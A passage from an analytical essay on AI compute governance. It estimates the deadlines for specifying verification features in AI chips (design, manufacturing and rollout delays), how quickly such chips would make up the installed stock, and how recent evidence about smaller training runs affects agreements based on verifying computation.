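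The third delay depends on the required cluster size. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, as the largest known training run. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% of that rate, each chip performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so a run of Grok 4's size needs about 160,000 H100s or their equivalent. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's site in Abilene had the equivalent of 130,000 H100s in late September 2025 and 250,000 by late December, so the site reached the required size roughly a year after Blackwell's first production shipments. Cloud companies have installed Rubin faster, so nine months is a reasonable central value for *R*.

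The fast case below assumes that AI halves the design work and removes most of the testing after the first chips come back. The slow case uses the longest design time and adds six months for a correction like Blackwell's. Firmware doesn't require tape-out or manufacturing, so its lead time includes only writing it and rolling it out.

| Feature | Months (*D* + *F* + *R*) | Latest date for a run in January 2028 | Latest date for a run in January 2030 |
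|---|---|---|---|
| New circuit, fast | 11 + 12 + 6 = 29 | August 2025 | August 2027 |
| New circuit, central | 22 + 14 + 9 = 45 | April 2024 | April 2026 |
| New circuit, slow | 36 + 20 + 12 = 68 | May 2022 | May 2024 |
| Secure processor and enclosure added to existing chips | 12 to 36 | January 2025 to January 2027 | January 2027 to January 2029 |
| Firmware, with the manufacturer's help | 12 | January 2027 | January 2029 |
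| Location check that has to withstand a state | 24 to 48 | January 2024 to January 2026 | January 2026 to January 2028 |

For a run in January 2028, every deadline for specifying new silicon features has passed. The chips for that run will have whatever circuits Nvidia, Google and the others have already designed. Firmware for the same run would have to be specified next month if it took the full year that Petrie allowed to reach both new chips and those already sold. The ranges for added devices and the state-proof location check come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which assumed an emergency effort, so it is safer to plan around the earlier end of each range.

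For 2030, the central date passed eight months ago, but the fast case leaves eight months. How much AI will speed up chip projects therefore matters, and Wang (2026) works through some scenarios in *Between Spark and Silicon*. For a chip taken all the way to a qualified die, the scenarios save between 14% and 50% of the total time, with 32% in the middle. Applied to the 36 months from the start of design to first deliveries, a 14% saving would move the central date to September 2026, 32% to about March 2027 and 50% to October 2027. Wang chose the inputs by hand and warns that the results are not forecasts. The same paper cites a 2024 industry survey in which only 14% of chip projects worked on the first attempt and 75% ran late, so Rubin may have gone better than most.

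Google's experience suggests a shorter cycle. In 2019, *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* gave 18 to 24 months as the time needed to design a machine-learning chip, manufacture it and install it in a data center. That would put the deadline for specifying a feature needed by January 2030 between January and July 2028. However, those chips were simpler than Feynman will be, and Google designed them for its own machines.

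### Product schedules make the deadline earlier

The formula treats tape-out as something that can happen in any month, but a circuit has to go into an actual product. The deadline is therefore better written as

*S* = *P* − *D*

where *P* is the tape-out of the last suitable product that can still reach a large cluster by *T*. With the central values, a chip for January 2030 must tape out by February 2028. The last new Nvidia architecture to do so is Feynman, whose tape-out probably falls between May and November 2027. Counting back 22 months gives a deadline between July 2025 and January 2026, three to nine months earlier than the simple formula.

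If AI halves the design work, the deadline for Feynman falls between June and December 2026, so under the most favorable assumptions, a specification would have to reach Nvidia's designers this month. The August 2027 date in the table applies only if Nvidia gives a revised Feynman a new die and ships it by the summer of 2029. Nvidia could add a small block later than a major one, but nobody outside the company knows how full Feynman's layout is.

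Software can make the deadline even earlier unless programmers start early. If software took 18 months after the first systems, as it did with the H100, it would be the last part ready, and the central estimate of the latest date to specify a feature needed by January 2030 would move from April 2026 to July 2025. None of these dates includes time to pass a law, which matters if manufacturers won't add the feature until they have to.

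### How fast new chips outnumber old ones

An agreement that caps all large training runs depends on the feature's share of the whole installed stock. Suppose the stock doubles every *d* months, owners retire nothing, and a fraction *f* of new chips carry the feature. If the stock is *K* when those chips first arrive, it is *K* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* months, and everything above the original *K* is new. The share of the stock with the feature is

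*f* × (1 − 2^(−*t*/*d*))

With *d* = 10 and *f* = 1, the share is 50% after 10 months and 75% after 20. Petrie and Aarne assumed 2.3-fold yearly growth for Nvidia chips, which implies a doubling time of 10 months.

Growth has been somewhat faster than that. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts the average since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year. More recently, Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, a doubling time of just under nine months. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter also doubles every nine months. If additions keep growing at a steady rate, total capacity eventually grows at the same rate, so nine months is a fair value for *d* on either measure. Using it raises the shares in the example to 54% after 10 months and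 79% after 20.

| Scenario | Share after 12 months | Share after 24 months | Months to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average growth since 2022 (*d* = 7) | 70% | 91% | 23 |
| Current growth (*d* = 9) | 60% | 84% | 30 |
| Slower growth (*d* = 12) | 50% | 75% | 40 |
| Much slower growth (*d* = 24) | 29% | 50% | 80 |
| Current growth, Nvidia chips only (*f* = 0.6) | 36% | 51% | Never |
| Current growth, all makers except Google (*f* = 0.67) | 40% | 56% | Never |

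A slowdown would greatly reduce coverage. Bogaart and colleagues mention some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

The formula also assumes that all new chips have the feature from the first day, but in practice new products replace old ones gradually. In Epoch AI's sales estimates, the Hopper generation made up about 8% of the computing power Nvidia sold in the third quarter of 2022, 70% two quarters later, and 98% by the end of 2023. At current growth, a ramp like that has the same long-run effect on coverage as delaying the feature by about seven months. Blackwell Ultra also took over quickly. By January 2026, its B300 chip accounted for most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 for less than a tenth, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*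 (2026).

### Leaving out a manufacturer

Coverage can never exceed *f*, however long the parties wait. Nvidia chips account for just over 60% of the world's AI computing power, so if only Nvidia adopted a feature, its coverage would level off near 60%.

Google's share is harder to calculate. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You) estimates that Broadcom, which produces the TPU for Google, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in its third fiscal quarter of 2026. If the world's stock started the year at 15 million H100-equivalents and grows 2.6-fold over the year, it gains an average of about 6 million a quarter, so TPUs would be about a third of the additions. An agreement that covered only Nvidia's chips would leave out all TPUs.

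Huawei supplied around 5% of the AI chip capacity added worldwide in 2025. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates its output that year at 530,000 H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, the global stock tripled over the same year, which means an increase of about 10 million. Coverage of the new chips could therefore average 95% worldwide without Huawei's. But Huawei's chips are concentrated in China, and an American negotiator would care much more about coverage there than about the global average. For a treaty between two states, each side should run the formula on the other's stock.

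### When owners retire chips

There is less evidence on chip lifetimes than on sales. Petrie and Aarne's range of 2.7 to 3.9 years covers only frontier development, and owners can use the chips for other purposes long after that. Google's engineers wrote in 2019 that a chip must last at least three years to be economically viable. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI mostly rents computing power on long contracts, so its chips stay in the fleet for several years.

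If owners retire every chip after *L* months, the stock contains only chips from the last *L* months, and the share becomes

*f* × (1 − 2^(−*t*/*d*)) / (1 − 2^(−*L*/*d*))

for any *t* up to *L*. With nine-month doubling and a three-year lifetime, coverage after 24 months rises from 84% to 90%. A five-year lifetime adds less than one percentage point, because five-year-old chips are a tiny part of a stock that grows this fast. Retirement matters more in a slowdown. If the stock doubles only every two years, a five-year lifetime raises coverage after 24 months from 50% to 61%.

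The same arithmetic supports the case for firmware features. If the stock tripled in 2025 to 15 million H100-equivalents and grows 2.6-fold in 2026, it will reach about 39 million by the end of 2026, of which only about 5 million will predate 2025. A firmware feature that needed recent security circuits would lose little coverage by excluding the older chips, provided that each manufacturer's recent chips had those circuits.

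### Which chips will train the models

Developers have good reason to use their newest chips for their largest runs, since those chips do more work per watt and have faster links. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, faster than the stock as a whole has grown. A feature could therefore reach the leading clusters well before it reached half of all chips. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's additions each year resemble Nvidia's sales that year, after some delay for installation.

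The largest clusters in early 2028 will still predate Feynman. Epoch AI lists Meta's planned Hyperion site at 3.7 million H100-equivalents on January 1, 2028, months before Feynman is due. At 40% of peak speed, Hyperion could perform a run of 10²⁸ operations, 20 times the size of Grok 4's, in about 78 days. It could still do so in January 2030. A developer that wanted to avoid a feature in Feynman could keep training there, though training would use more electricity and take longer than on Feynman chips.

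Such a site would be too small if training computation kept growing at its past rate. Epoch AI reports that the computation used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend continued from Grok 4 to January 2030, a training run would then take around 7 × 10²⁹ operations. It would occupy about 225 million H100-equivalents for 90 days. That is a third of the world's stock, even if the stock keeps growing at its current rate, so a run that large seems unlikely.

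Anthropic has now released evidence that training runs can be much smaller than outsiders had assumed. Kaplan (2026) disclosed on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that most Claude models released this year were trained with under 10²⁶ operations. That total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from graded attempts at tasks. Some of these models advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), which reports further comments by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and thinks progress may speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs do not grow much.

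A run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. Colossus 1, which opened in 2024 and now has about 280,000 H100-equivalents, could finish it in ten days. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest. If Colossus 2 has reached the 1.1 million H100-equivalents planned for July, Horinger has about 77,000 and could finish the run in five or six weeks at the same efficiency.

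backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computation. Vladimir Nesov replied there that it depends on how much computation the more dangerous abilities need. Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, and Nesov thinks the largest ones probably exceeded 10²⁶. Nesov guesses that the company's next large run, in January 2027, will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷. This is a sensible reply for models at the frontier, and a run of that size would still stand out, since it needs nearly half a million H100-equivalents for 90 days.

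The outlook is less reassuring for models that trail the frontier. Nesov estimates that new training methods in 2026 made computation about three times as effective. If that happened every year, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take only about 4 × 10²⁴ operations by the end of 2029, or 1,200 H100s running for 90 days. A state could hide that many in an ordinary building. McCandlish said that Anthropic has recommended since June that the regulatory threshold for training runs be lowered from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations. An agreement with that threshold would have to account for clusters of about 3,200 H100s.

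### Which input moves the answer most

For a single cluster in January 2030, design time affects the deadline most of the three delays. Varying *D* from 11 to 36 months moves the deadline by 25 months, while the plausible range for *F* moves it by eight and the range for *R* by six. Design time also has the least public evidence.

The share of the stock that an agreement must cover has a larger effect. Reaching 90% takes 30 months at current growth, plus seven for the ramp. Replacing the nine months for building one cluster with these 37 raises the total from 45 months to 73, so reaching 90% by January 2030 would have required a specification by December 2023. A specification delivered this month would reach 90% coverage in about January 2033, if every large manufacturer adopted it and had a suitable product ready. If the stock doubled only every two years, reaching 90% would take 50 months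 longer.

The size of the runs an agreement must catch matters most, because it determines whether 90% is close to enough. If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, about 260 million H100-equivalents will be in place when Feynman ships at the end of 2028. Those chips could carry out some 8,000 runs of 10²⁶ operations at once, and adding new chips would not reduce that capacity. A cap at that level would work only once the old chips had worn out or inspectors had them under control. Suppose chips built to a specification delivered now first shipped in December 2029, and manufacturers needed another 18 months to stop selling chips without the feature. The last of the old chips would then leave service in mid-2034 if owners kept them for three years, or in mid-2036 if they kept them for five.

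Governments could shorten that wait by buying out the old chips. Replacing this year's 39 million H100-equivalents would cost about $1.2 trillion at the $30,000 per H100 that Baker and colleagues used, though newer chips provide more computing power per dollar. Moving the old chips to declared sites and monitoring them with inspectors, network taps and power meters would probably cost far less and would not depend on any tape-out.
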